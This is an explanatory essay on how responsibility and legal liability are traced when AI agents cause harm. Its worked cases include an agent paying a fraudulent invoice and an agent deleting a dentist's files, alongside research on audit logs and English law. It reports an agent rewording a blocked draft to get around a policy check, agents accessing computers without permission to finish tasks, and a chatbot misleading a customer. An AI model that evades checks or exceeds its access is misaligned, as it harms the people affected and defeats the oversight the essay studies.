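Ordinary conduct can still be careless, and some of the six parties were more careless than others. The firm that built the agent designed a check that the agent itself could defeat, a flaw it could have noticed without knowing about the model update. The finance manager let one agent both edit supplier records and prepare payments, two jobs that accountants have long kept separate to prevent this kind of fraud. The model developer has a better excuse, unless its own tests had shown the new version accepting false letters. The clerk has an even better one, since Thompson's standard is what an average clerk could have done in 40 seconds,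 which is probably very little. Reed and colleagues expect people who approve an AI system's suggestions to start rubber-stamping them eventually, and they make the employer responsible for preventing this through training and procedures.

Other customers may have switched on the same permission as carelessly as the furniture maker did, but been lucky enough never to receive a false invoice. The philosopher Joel Feinberg's categories of group liability, listed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, allow for faults like theirs that do not contribute to the harm.

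Investigators would also struggle to say when anyone decided to pay the fraudster. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, calls this "decision diffusion" and expects it to occur in agent systems along with scattered evidence and unclear responsibility. In his simpler example from fraud detection, a model scores a transaction at 0.72, below the 0.75 threshold for human review. The payment goes through and later proves fraudulent. Either the score was too low or the threshold was too high, and different teams may be in charge of each. The furniture maker's problem is similar, except that the parts of its system belong to different companies, each with its own logs. Solozobov has not yet tested this conceptual analysis on working agents.

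### The person nearest the failure

The clerk's name is on the approval, so the furniture maker may well blame her first. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, called this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone folds in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame and so protect the system and its makers, even if that person had little control over what happened.

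According to an article on AIhub, Elish's idea leaves out that the same people routinely and quietly correct the system's mistakes, while the system gets the credit for being reliable. If the clerk had caught nine false invoices the year before, her employer might have taken the clean accounts as evidence that the agent worked.

The best-known case of this kind is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was walking her bicycle across a road at night when an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit her. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the automated system failed.

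The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict her path. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It did not detect an imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, and then it delayed hard braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay to avoid sudden stops for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving.

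The Board nevertheless concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all of them to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which the Board said removed a safeguard. The Board also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

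In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The company had already settled privately with members of Herzberg's family, and later sold its self-driving division. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

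The case fits Elish's idea only in part. Vasquez had a steering wheel, a brake and several seconds, which is more control than the clerk had over the invoice. But people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and Uber had removed the colleague who might have noticed her looking down. Several people at the company made choices that turned her lapse into a death, but only she was convicted of a crime.

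### When agents of different firms meet

The furniture maker at least chose its own agent and could have looked into how the supplier built it. It has no such relationship with other companies' agents, which can together cause a loss even when no one commits fraud and each agent works as intended.

Suppose a haulage company's billing agent resends an invoice under a new number whenever an hour passes without confirmation of payment. A furniture maker's agent pays every new haulage invoice at once to earn a discount, but sends its confirmations in a single batch at night. The billing agent sends a $3,000 invoice at nine in the morning and repeats it every hour until five in the afternoon. The furniture maker's agent pays all nine invoices, a total of $27,000 for one delivery. Either agent would probably have worked well with a person on the other side, who would have queried the second invoice.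 Neither company would have found the problem by testing its own agent alone.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort these systems by how much governance the agents share. An organisation that runs every agent in a system can change or stop any of them. If several organisations put agents into a marketplace with agreed rules, none of them can change or stop every agent, and their conflicting incentives cause new kinds of failure. On the open internet, agents may interact with no central authority over them. Reid and colleagues conclude that some failures are beyond any single organisation's control.

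In such cases it makes more sense to ask who could have prevented the loss than who did something wrong. If the two agents had met in a marketplace, its operator could have required a delivery number on every invoice, so that the furniture maker's agent would recognise a duplicate. On the open internet, nobody can impose that rule.

The furniture maker could still have protected itself with a limit of $5,000 a day for each supplier, which would have stopped the agent after the first payment, whatever the other agent did. Reid and colleagues are right that one company can't remove the cause of such a failure, but it can often limit its losses. A company that sets no spending limit for its agent has a weaker claim to be blameless.

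### How engineers share fault

Many more firms contribute to an airliner or an oil rig than to a purchasing agent, yet engineers have long managed to build them and investigate their failures. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, notes that the problems are not specific to software. One inquiry he cites examined the first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 40 seconds after its launch in 1996. Its builders had reused guidance software from the Ariane 4. The new rocket flew a different path, which produced a number too large for the space the program had set aside for it, and the guidance system shut down. Although the software had done what its specification required and several organisations had taken part in the decision to reuse it, an inquiry board identified the assumption that nobody had rechecked in about six weeks.

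In the invoice case, the furniture maker's safeguards also depended on an assumption, that the model would question changed bank details. Engineers deal with this by making someone responsible for rechecking assumptions whenever a part changes. Thompson's *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), which discusses the Deepwater Horizon oil spill among other cases, recommends a similar approach for public bodies. They would give particular people the duty of oversight in advance, so that an inquiry does not have to search for a culprit afterwards. The furniture maker could have made one manager responsible for approving every new permission and testing the agent with a batch of false invoices after every model update. That manager would probably have found the problem in April.

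This method relies on conditions that AI supply chains often lack. An aircraft manufacturer knows its suppliers, and they cannot change a part after the aircraft is certified without telling the manufacturer. A company that rents a model over the internet may get no useful notice when the model changes. Cobbe and colleagues add that the firms involved, and the path data takes between them, can differ from one use to the next. They conclude that risk management is arguably unsuitable for such systems, because often nobody knows enough about both how a model was made and how it is used.

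That seems too pessimistic for the furniture maker, which doesn't need to know how the model was trained to find out whether its agent pays false invoices. It could test the agent with a few dozen fake ones in an afternoon. Reed and colleagues propose a division of duties that suits this case better. The business that uses the AI would stay primarily responsible, and its suppliers would have duties based on what they contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The model developer might then have to warn its customers before an update, and the furniture maker would have to act on the warning.

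The engineers' approach is much harder to apply to the haulage invoices. A rocket project has a lead contractor that can order everyone else to recheck their work, but two agents that meet on the open internet have no one in that role.

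## Tracing a harm back to a person or firm

To recover its $48,000 from another firm, the furniture maker has to show which system changed the timber supplier's bank details, on whose authority, whether a rule prohibited the change, and whether the company would have lost the money anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review of AI safety research, says investigators will probably need to know both which agent caused a harm and what authority it acted under.

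In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) add that an auditor must know the context of an action and whether the evidence is trustworthy. In their example, a log shows that an agent looked up customer records and then sent an email. The log omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first draft, the agent reworded it, and a person approved the second attempt. Without those steps, an auditor cannot tell a routine email from a successful attempt to get around the policy.

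A single missing field in a log can leave an investigation inconclusive. Suppose the furniture maker requires a person to approve every change of bank details, but its log has no field for approvals. Nobody can then tell from the log whether the agent broke the rule, however many other events the log contains. Nian and colleagues call the question undecidable, which is different from finding that the agent complied.

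### Identifying the agent

Thousands of agents may run on the same model, so the model's name does not identify the one that caused the harm. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes an identifier for each instance, or individual running system. It compares the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which links the aircraft to its incident and maintenance history. A customer account does not identify the agent either, since the furniture maker may run ten agents under one account. Reid and colleagues want identifiers that can also distinguish an agent from the sub-agents it starts for parts of a job. That may be difficult, since *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) found no method for determining when an agent has created a sub-agent.

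The dentist's server probably recorded an IP address, the number of the internet connection that the agent used. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), an IP address may not reliably identify a particular agent, since many agents can share the same address. A separate identifier for each agent would also help someone stop the right one without cutting off the developer's other customers. But attackers can steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users. An agent that logs in with a guessed password also doesn't need to show an identifier, so identifiers work best with services that refuse agents without one.

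### Recording who gave permission

An identifier leads to a person only if some record connects the two. A digital signature is one way to create that record. For example, a finance manager has a secret key, which software uses to compute a code from a document. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code came from the manager's key and that nobody has changed the document since.

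The manager could sign a permission that lets the purchasing agent edit suppliers' addresses, but not their bank details, until 31 December. The accounting system would check the permission before accepting any change. Tobin South and colleagues proposed signed delegation of this kind for AI agents in 2025. Nian and colleagues point out that it covers the moment of authorisation but not what the agent does afterwards.

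A signature also doesn't prove that the signer thought about the document. The finance manager who switched on the broader setting in April would probably have signed a permission for whole supplier records. But the signed permission would at least show who allowed the change and exactly what they permitted.

### Keeping logs that reveal tampering

Reid and colleagues recommend logging each agent's actions, its intermediate outputs and the messages it passes to other agents. Such a log is weak evidence if its owner can edit it unnoticed. Nian and colleagues grade the protection from 0 to 3:

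| Level | Protection | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace |
| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries |
| 2 | Hash-chained | A change to one entry breaks the links after it |
| 3 | Signed | Outsiders can check the log without relying on the system that produced it |

A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from data. In a hash chain, the software calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint. If someone alters entry 40, the fingerprints from that point on no longer match.

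The owner of a log could still rewrite the whole chain and sign it again. To prevent this, the owner can send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as an insurer, every hour. *Audita*, the method by Du and Chen, similarly gives the machine vendor, operator, insurer and regulator the same fingerprint of each sealed part of the record. Signing a log after the accident is much less useful because the signature cannot show whether the log was changed earlier.

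Speed does not seem to be a serious obstacle to checking and logging an agent's actions. Nian and colleagues describe a tool that checks each action before the agent carries it out and adds a signed entry to a hash-chained log. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 actions, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. The tool stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. But members of the same team built the tool, and nobody has yet shown a complete audit of a working system with it.

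It is hard to compensate for a lost log. The team also tested a method that hides a statistical pattern in each agent's writing so that an auditor can tell which agent wrote which text. In groups of four to six agents, it assigned 82% to 87% of the text correctly. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, its accuracy in naming the agent was only 22% to 24%, though the alternatives reached at most 4%.

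### Naming an owner in advance

Even with a perfect log, the invoice fraud would trace back to several people at several firms. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend, much as Thompson does for public bodies, deciding beforehand who is accountable, such as the system's owner or whoever approves its actions. If the furniture maker put one manager in charge of the purchasing agent's permissions and testing, that manager could also keep its logs, receive complaints about it and switch it off. A manager who could not switch it off would be in much the same position as the clerk.

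### How much of the chain a log recovers

Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how well a log supports assigning responsibility. Both use the chain from whatever carried out an action back to the person or organisation that started it. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions whose whole chain can be recovered from the log. Attribution chain depth is the average number of links that can be recovered per action, counting back from the action until the first missing link.

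Suppose a clerk gives a job to a coordinating agent, which passes it to a payments agent, which uses a payment tool. Every payment then has a chain of four links. The table compares what two logs show about the chains behind the same five payments.

| Payment | Links recovered by log A | Links recovered by log B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 |
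| Attribution completeness | 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 | 0 ÷ 5 = 0 |
| Attribution chain depth | 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4 | 15 ÷ 5 = 3.0 |

Log B has the greater depth but never reaches the clerk, while log A reaches the clerk twice. Someone trying to find who is answerable would prefer log A, so completeness is the more useful measure for assigning responsibility. Depth helps engineers see where the chain tends to break. The tool with the 8.3-millisecond delay recorded which component carried out each action but only part of the chain behind it.

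Both measures count actions that are entirely missing from the log. Investigators of a real accident may not know how many actions are missing, so the measures suit tests in which the researchers know everything that happened.

### Measuring what would have happened otherwise

A full chain shows who took part but not how much each participant mattered. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure based on what would have happened if things had been different. A cause has a degree of responsibility of

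1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause alone. Anything that did not cause the outcome scores 0.

Suppose a candidate wins a vote 11 to 0. No single voter could have changed the result. If five of the others had voted the other way, the count would have been 6 to 5, and each remaining supporter's vote would have been decisive. Here k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate instead wins 6 to 5, any one supporter could have reversed the result, so k is 0 and each of the six supporters has a degree of responsibility of 1.

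The scores of the six supporters in the close vote add up to 6, and those of the eleven in the unanimous vote add up to about 1.8. Because the scores don't add up to 1, a court could not use them directly as each person's share of the damages.

Suppose a payment goes wrong after two safeguards fail, each run by a different firm. Repairing either one would have prevented the loss, so k is 0 for both and each failure scores 1. Neither firm can lower its score by blaming the other, and the same would be true with ten failed safeguards. Now suppose two agents each order the deletion of the same file, and either order would have been enough. The outcome depends on one order only if the other is absent, so k is 1 and each scores 1/2. With 100 such agents, each would score 1/100, which illustrates the problem of many hands.

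The choice of model can considerably change how much responsibility a person or firm is assigned. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes a vote in which one person controls 1,000 votes and another controls one. If the first may split the votes, a 500–500 split would make the single vote decisive, so the second voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If the first must cast the 1,000 votes together, the single vote can never matter, and the second voter's degree of responsibility is 0. Someone has to decide which alternatives were realistic, and firms in a dispute will disagree about that.

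### From cause to blame

Investigators might conclude that the furniture maker would have kept its money if the old model had still been running, if the manager had withheld the permission or if the clerk had refused the payment. Each of the three then has a degree of responsibility of 1, although the clerk had 40 seconds to decide and saw a green tick. Chockler and Halpern address this with a separate measure, blame, which averages a person's degree of responsibility over the situations the person considered possible beforehand.

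They illustrate it with a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Invented probabilities can illustrate the difference between the clerk and the manager. If the clerk reasonably believed that one ticked invoice in 2,000 was false, her degree of blame is 0.0005. If the manager should have expected a 30% chance that the new permission would let a false invoice through, the manager's degree of blame is 0.3. If blame were based on actual beliefs instead, a manager who never thought about fraud would have a degree of blame of 0. Chockler and Halpern leave the law to decide whether to use what people believed or what they should have believed.

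Even the second measure is narrower than moral blame, because it leaves out a person's intentions and the alternatives they had. A manager who accepted a 30% risk to save lives would get the same score as one who accepted it to avoid an hour of typing.

### Testing the method on groups of agents

Du and Chen built *Audita* on this measure. Every agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it is acting on. After an accident, the software discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, grades the rest, and reruns the incident without each suspected cause to check that the harm becomes less likely. It then judges each agent on the parts of a negligence case: whether the agent had a duty, whether it broke the duty, whether the breach caused the outcome, and how bad the outcome was. Breach and causation are separate findings, so an agent can be responsible for either one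 without the other.

In one test, six agents solved school maths problems. One planned the work, three solved the problem, one combined their answers and one checked the result. Du and Chen introduced faults, ran three sets of 480 cases and compared the grades with the correct ones. *Audita*'s average error was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model that read the log and named one agent as responsible. In at least 95% of the failures, a solver and the agent combining the answers were jointly responsible, so naming only one agent left out at least one other that shared responsibility.

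The comparison somewhat favours *Audita*, because the correct grades were based on the same definition of responsibility that it uses. When the researchers removed its rules about duties, its error rose to 0.408. The test shows that the software calculates the intended quantity well, but not that a court would reach the same result.

Another test used a simulated robot facility, with incidents modelled on 42 public records of robot accidents. *Audita* graded every type of incident correctly. It also blamed nobody in 300 accidents that had no culprit. Language models named someone every time, even though the instructions allowed them to answer "none". An investigator who asks a chatbot to find the culprit in the logs will therefore probably be given one, even if nobody was at fault.

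Forged entries framed an innocent agent in all 450 trials with an unsigned log and in none with the signed one. Insiders with valid keys were harder to handle. In all 600 trials, they arranged events so that a rule-abiding agent became a real cause of the harm, though *Audita* never found that agent in breach.

These results depend on rerunning the incident exactly, which requires fixed model weights and settings. A company that rents its model over the internet usually cannot do this and would get only a statistical estimate. On 184 recorded failures that nobody could rerun, a reduced version of *Audita* identified the right agent 41% of the time, no better than the language models, which scored 41% to 51%. The verdicts also depend heavily on who writes the duties. Changing the duties but not the causal facts reversed the finding on culpability in about 70% of cases.

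### Dividing responsibility when chance plays a part

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) study accidents that might have happened even if everyone had behaved well. To attribute responsibility, they use the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages how much each participant adds across every possible order of joining. They support their approach with proofs and worked examples.

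In their main example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow and neither brakes, so they crash. If they had braked, car 1 would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6. The chance of a crash with both braking is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. It is 0.6 if only car 1 refuses to brake, 0.2 if only car 2 refuses, and 1 if both do. Each car's responsibility is the average of what its refusal adds when the other brakes and when the other doesn't:

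Car 1: ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64

Car 2: ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24

Car 1 gets more because it had the better chance of stopping. The two figures add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the risk that the snow would have caused a crash anyway. Unlike Chockler and Halpern's scores, these figures could serve as a starting point for dividing costs. But calculating them requires knowing the probabilities, which are much harder to determine for an agent on the open internet than for brakes on snow.

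The Shapley value also ignores duties. It was the closest competitor to *Audita* on the maths problems, with an error of 0.223, and it did better than *Audita* when the agents used the smallest of the three models tested.

### What the records leave out

A log can show that the purchasing agent read the fraudster's letter and then changed the account number, but not that the letter caused the change. Nian and colleagues note that ordinary logs record each step but not what the step relied on, so investigators have to infer the connection. The citations in *Audita* help, but they are only the agent's own account of why it acted. Rerunning the case without the letter would provide better evidence, if the old version of the model still exists.

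The firms with the best records often have the most to lose from them. Chan and colleagues explain that a deployer can generally see everything an agent receives and produces. The dentist sees almost none of it, and would need a court order to get it if the agency refused to cooperate. Tamper-evident logs make entries harder to change, but they do not stop a firm from recording very little. Agents may also communicate outside the log. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination between agents off the recorded channel, *Audita* failed to trace about 16% of the responsibility, though it did not assign that share to anyone else.

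Detailed logs can themselves cause harm. A complete record of what the travel agency's agent opened on the dentist's server might include her patients' X-rays, which the agency has no right to keep. Firms can redact such material or store only its fingerprint, which an auditor could later use to check whether a file is the same one without seeing its contents. Nian and colleagues suggest both, but they have not established how much an auditor could still prove from the resulting logs.

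### Whether to make traceability compulsory

Anita Srinivasan, a law student writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, wants regulators to require a record whenever one AI agent hands work to another, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. She would also require a standard identity that links every agent to its developer. Without such records, she argues, a victim has almost no way to prove which of several firms' agents caused the harm, and a court has no basis for dividing the fault. Technical standards for much of this already exist, so in her view the missing part is a legal duty to use them.

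A good economic argument supports her position. A firm pays for its own logs, but much of the benefit goes to victims and to other firms that would otherwise be suspected too. If logging is voluntary, a careless firm may be better off keeping no evidence against itself.

One argument against requiring identity and logging schemes is that the technology is new. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* considers it too early to say whether they will work at scale, and mentions cost, compatibility with existing systems and tampering as problems. Chan and colleagues did not call for immediate adoption of the measures they studied, because they first wanted to understand the effects on privacy and the concentration of power. A badly designed rule could be expensive for small firms and give a few big providers detailed records of everyone's activities.

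Most of these objections apply to logging everything. A narrower duty would require firms to log only handoffs between firms and actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments, deletions and changes of permission. Each firm would also name an owner for every agent and deposit the fingerprints of its log with an outsider. This would have given the furniture maker most of what it needed at modest cost. It would help much less when an agent's operator wants to stay hidden, because that operator would ignore the rule and the victim would have only an IP address.

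## How the law assigns liability for AI errors

Even if the logs show which system changed the timber supplier's bank details, the furniture maker still needs a legal reason why another firm should repay its $48,000. Each possible reason requires proof of different facts. The furniture maker would start with its contracts with some of the firms involved, but the dentist has no contract with any of them and would need a different legal basis.

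Courts have decided few cases about AI errors, so lawyers rely heavily on opinions about how existing rules would apply. The most detailed one for England and Wales is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement, published on 7 July 2026 according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). It covers unintentional harm. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, chairs the taskforce. The statement does not bind any court, but the law firm Mills & Reeve expects it to influence judges.

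The taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". That phrase alone might include a thermostat, but the taskforce narrows it with three features: an unpredictable relationship between input and output, reasoning that people cannot inspect, and limited user control over the result.

### Contracts between firms

To win a contract claim, the furniture maker must show that the other firm made a promise and broke it, that the breach caused the loss, and that nothing in the contract blocks the claim. The taskforce expects contracts to remain the "primary basis" for allocating liability within an AI supply chain (quoted in Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI*, 2026).

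With AI, the difficult part of a contract claim is often what the firm promised. If the firm that built the purchasing agent promised that it would never pay an invoice with changed bank details, one such payment is a breach. If the firm promised only to build the agent with reasonable care, the payment is weak evidence of a breach, since carefully built models make mistakes too. A promise to catch 95% of false invoices is also hard to enforce, because one missed invoice is consistent with it and most customers receive too few false invoices to measure the rate.

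How much a firm has to pay depends on the terms it agreed to, which Enyo Law says include warranties, indemnities and limitation clauses. A warranty is a promise about the product, and an indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's losses. A limitation clause caps what a party has to pay, often by reference to the fees. Suppose the furniture maker pays $6,000 a year for its agent and the contract caps the builder's liability at one year's fees. Even if the builder admits breaking its promise, the furniture maker gets $6,000 and bears the other $42,000 of its loss.

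A customer with more bargaining power can shift more of the loss to the firm that built the application, but that firm may be unable to pass all of it on to the model developer. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* calls firms that build applications on other companies' models the "squeezed middle". Suppose the furniture maker had negotiated a $40,000 cap on the builder's liability, while the model developer's standard terms capped its liability to the builder at $2,000. If a fault in the model caused the loss, the builder would pay $40,000 and recover $2,000.

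Under English law, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence, and many other exclusions in contracts have to be reasonable. Judges are generally less willing to help a company that accepted a bad bargain than a consumer who did.

None of these terms limits what the dentist can claim. A contract generally binds only the parties to it, and she never agreed to the developer's cap or any other term. The terms can still determine who ultimately pays. If the travel agency had promised to indemnify the developer and she won $90,000 from the developer, the agency would have to reimburse the developer. If the agency had gone bankrupt by then, the developer would bear the loss, and she would still keep her money.

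### False statements by a chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy excluded applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that stated this policy.

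*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, treats a chatbot's misleading answer as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website. The airline could not explain why a customer should have trusted one page more than another. Its defence based on its contract terms also failed, because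 it never produced them.

The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. Air Canada gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure of about $380 a flight, which he remembered from a telephone call.

Nobody in the case had to explain how the chatbot worked or who had built it, which made the claim cheap enough for a passenger without a lawyer to bring. It also left the finding of negligence with little support, as the tribunal did not identify any test or check that a careful airline would have carried out. A better-prepared defendant might have produced months of test results to argue that it had taken reasonable care. Other courts also do not have to follow a small-claims decision.

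English courts would probably reach the same result on similar facts. Vos (2026) said in a Sydney speech, *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, that businesses are likely to be liable if their chatbots harm consumers with false information. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce attributes a chatbot's words to the business if the business presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. The developer of the underlying model usually makes no statement to the customer. A clear warning that nobody checks the answers may help the business, but the business might still have implied something about how well it had tested the chatbot.

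Deceit is harder to prove than negligent misrepresentation because the claimant must show that somebody knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. A chatbot cannot meet that requirement, so the claimant must show that the people who set its objectives or decided to use it had that state of mind.

Both claims require that a person relied on what the chatbot said. The dentist never spoke to the travel agency's agent, so neither claim would help her.

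### Negligence

The dentist would probably sue for negligence. She would have to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and fell below the standard of a reasonable person in its position. She would also have to prove that this failure caused her loss, and that loss of this kind was foreseeable.

The first requirement is harder to meet further up the supply chain. In the taskforce's example, a radiologist owes her patients a duty of care whether or not she uses AI to read their scans. The firm that built her scan-reading tool may also owe them one if it should have known the tool was likely to make dangerous errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. A company that supplied only the underlying general-purpose model probably owes no duty for uses it could not foresee.

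The taskforce takes a stricter view of harm from an AI system's autonomous acts. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's conclusion that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The law firm infers that a developer's exposure to liability grows with the system's autonomy.

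In the dentist's case, the developer could cite the first view and the dentist the second, so the outcome would depend largely on how a judge described the event. Nobody foresaw that an agent collecting hotel prices would delete a dental practice's X-rays. But developers have known for some time that an agent may use a computer without permission to finish a task, and the AI intrusions of 2026 made that very hard to deny. English judges usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, which favours the dentist.

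The taskforce thinks a developer is unlikely to be liable for an outsider's deliberate misuse of its system unless the system was obviously dangerous, or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. In rare cases a developer might owe a duty because it had created a "source of danger". A&O Shearman points to *Begum v Maran* (2021), where the Court of Appeal allowed a similar argument to proceed against a shipbroker. The broker had sold a ship for scrap knowing that it would probably go to a dangerous yard in Bangladesh.

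The taskforce compares the developer of a general-purpose model to a knife manufacturer who knows that some buyers will commit crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, because misuse of an AI model can do far more widespread damage. The comparison is also weak because a company that runs a model on its own computers can often watch how it is used and switch it off, which a knife manufacturer cannot do with its knives. That ability to prevent misuse should count against the developer under the taskforce's own test.

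An application developer may also owe a duty if it has sent out updates to deal with a risk, because a court may conclude that it assumed responsibility for that risk. This seems to give firms a reason not to update their products, but A&O Shearman thinks the effect will be small, since a firm that fails to fix a known danger is more likely to cause harm and to breach any duty it is found to owe.

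Businesses that owe a duty of care are held to a fairly demanding standard. A deployer may fall short by choosing an unsuitable model, failing to look into an untested supplier, or leaving the system's outputs unsupervised. The travel agency did not do the checks that would have shown what its agent could access. Professionals can also be negligent for not using AI. One of the taskforce's examples is an auditor with so many similar transactions to examine that no human could find the fraud among them.

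The dentist's weak password might reduce her award. If a judge found her 20% to blame for the $90,000 loss, she would receive $72,000. This defence, called contributory negligence, cannot remove the defendant's liability entirely.

The furniture maker would find it much harder to win a negligence claim. It lost money but suffered no injury or property damage, and English law rarely compensates such losses in negligence unless the defendant had taken on responsibility towards the claimant. The agency might argue that the dentist's loss was purely financial too, because deleting files does not damage the disk they were on.

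### Proving the cause

A claimant normally has to show that the loss would not have happened but for the defendant's failure. The dentist can show this fairly easily if the failure was giving the agent unrestricted internet access, because a restricted agent could not have reached her server. It is much harder if she blames how the developer trained the model. She would have to show that different training would have stopped this agent on this occasion, and the developer has most of the evidence.

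According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks English courts could help in several ways. Experts could rerun the task with different inputs or safeguards. If the defendant failed to keep records it should have kept, a judge could draw inferences against it or treat the claimant's evidence more generously. This would reduce the advantage a careless firm gets from keeping poor logs.

The furniture maker might also try to rely on *Fairchild* (2002), in which several employers had exposed workers to asbestos. Medical science could not show whose asbestos had caused the workers' cancer, so the House of Lords made an exception and accepted proof that each employer had materially increased the risk. Courts have not used this exception outside personal injury, so the furniture maker could not count on it.

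The taskforce's final statement also discusses "material contribution". According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), this principle applies when several careless parties contribute to one harm but no single contribution was necessary or sufficient for it. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) reports the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one staffed by people and one run by AI, which together raise a river's pollution above a threshold.

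The problem is clearer with three parties than with two. Suppose a clinic's booking website fails above 1,000 requests a second, and three companies' agents each send it 600, for a total of 1,800. If any one agent had sent nothing, the site would still have received 1,200 and failed, so each company can truthfully say that its own agent made no difference. Yet one agent alone would have done no harm. The clinic might lose against all three companies under the ordinary test, but it could succeed against each under material contribution.

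### Answering for somebody else's conduct

Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for its staff's wrongs. The claimant must prove that the worker committed a wrong and that it was sufficiently connected with the job.

The taskforce says that under English law a deployer can't be vicariously liable for an AI agent's errors in the way an employer is for a worker's. Vicarious liability passes on a liability that somebody else already has, and an AI system has none to pass on because it is not a legal person. Calling the system an "agent" doesn't change this, because in law an agent is a person with authority to act for another person, the principal, and a program is only a tool that the principal uses.

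If a clerk at the travel agency had carelessly deleted the X-rays while collecting prices, the dentist could recover damages from the agency without proving that its managers were at fault. Because software deleted them, she has to prove that somebody at the agency or the developer was careless. The agency therefore takes on less legal risk by replacing the clerk with an AI agent, even if the agent makes more mistakes.

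Some academic lawyers want to extend vicarious liability to AI. *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* addresses the concern that harm from unpredictable, self-modifying software may not be traceable to any human wrong. A legislature could treat an AI agent's act as an employee's and ask whether it would then have been a wrong. Choosing the standard is difficult because an agent may make mistakes that no employee would make and avoid many that employees commonly make.

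English law already goes further for a few relationships. A hospital must keep its patients safe and cannot pass that duty to a contractor. If an NHS trust buys a diagnostic tool and a defect in it harms a patient, the trust is liable even if it took every reasonable precaution. The patient sues the trust, which can then claim a contribution from the developer. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin note that such duties are rare but may also arise in prisons, care homes and schools. The agency has no such relationship with a dentist it does not know.

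### California's rule against blaming the machine

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Assembly Bill 316 added this rule to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46, effective January 2026.

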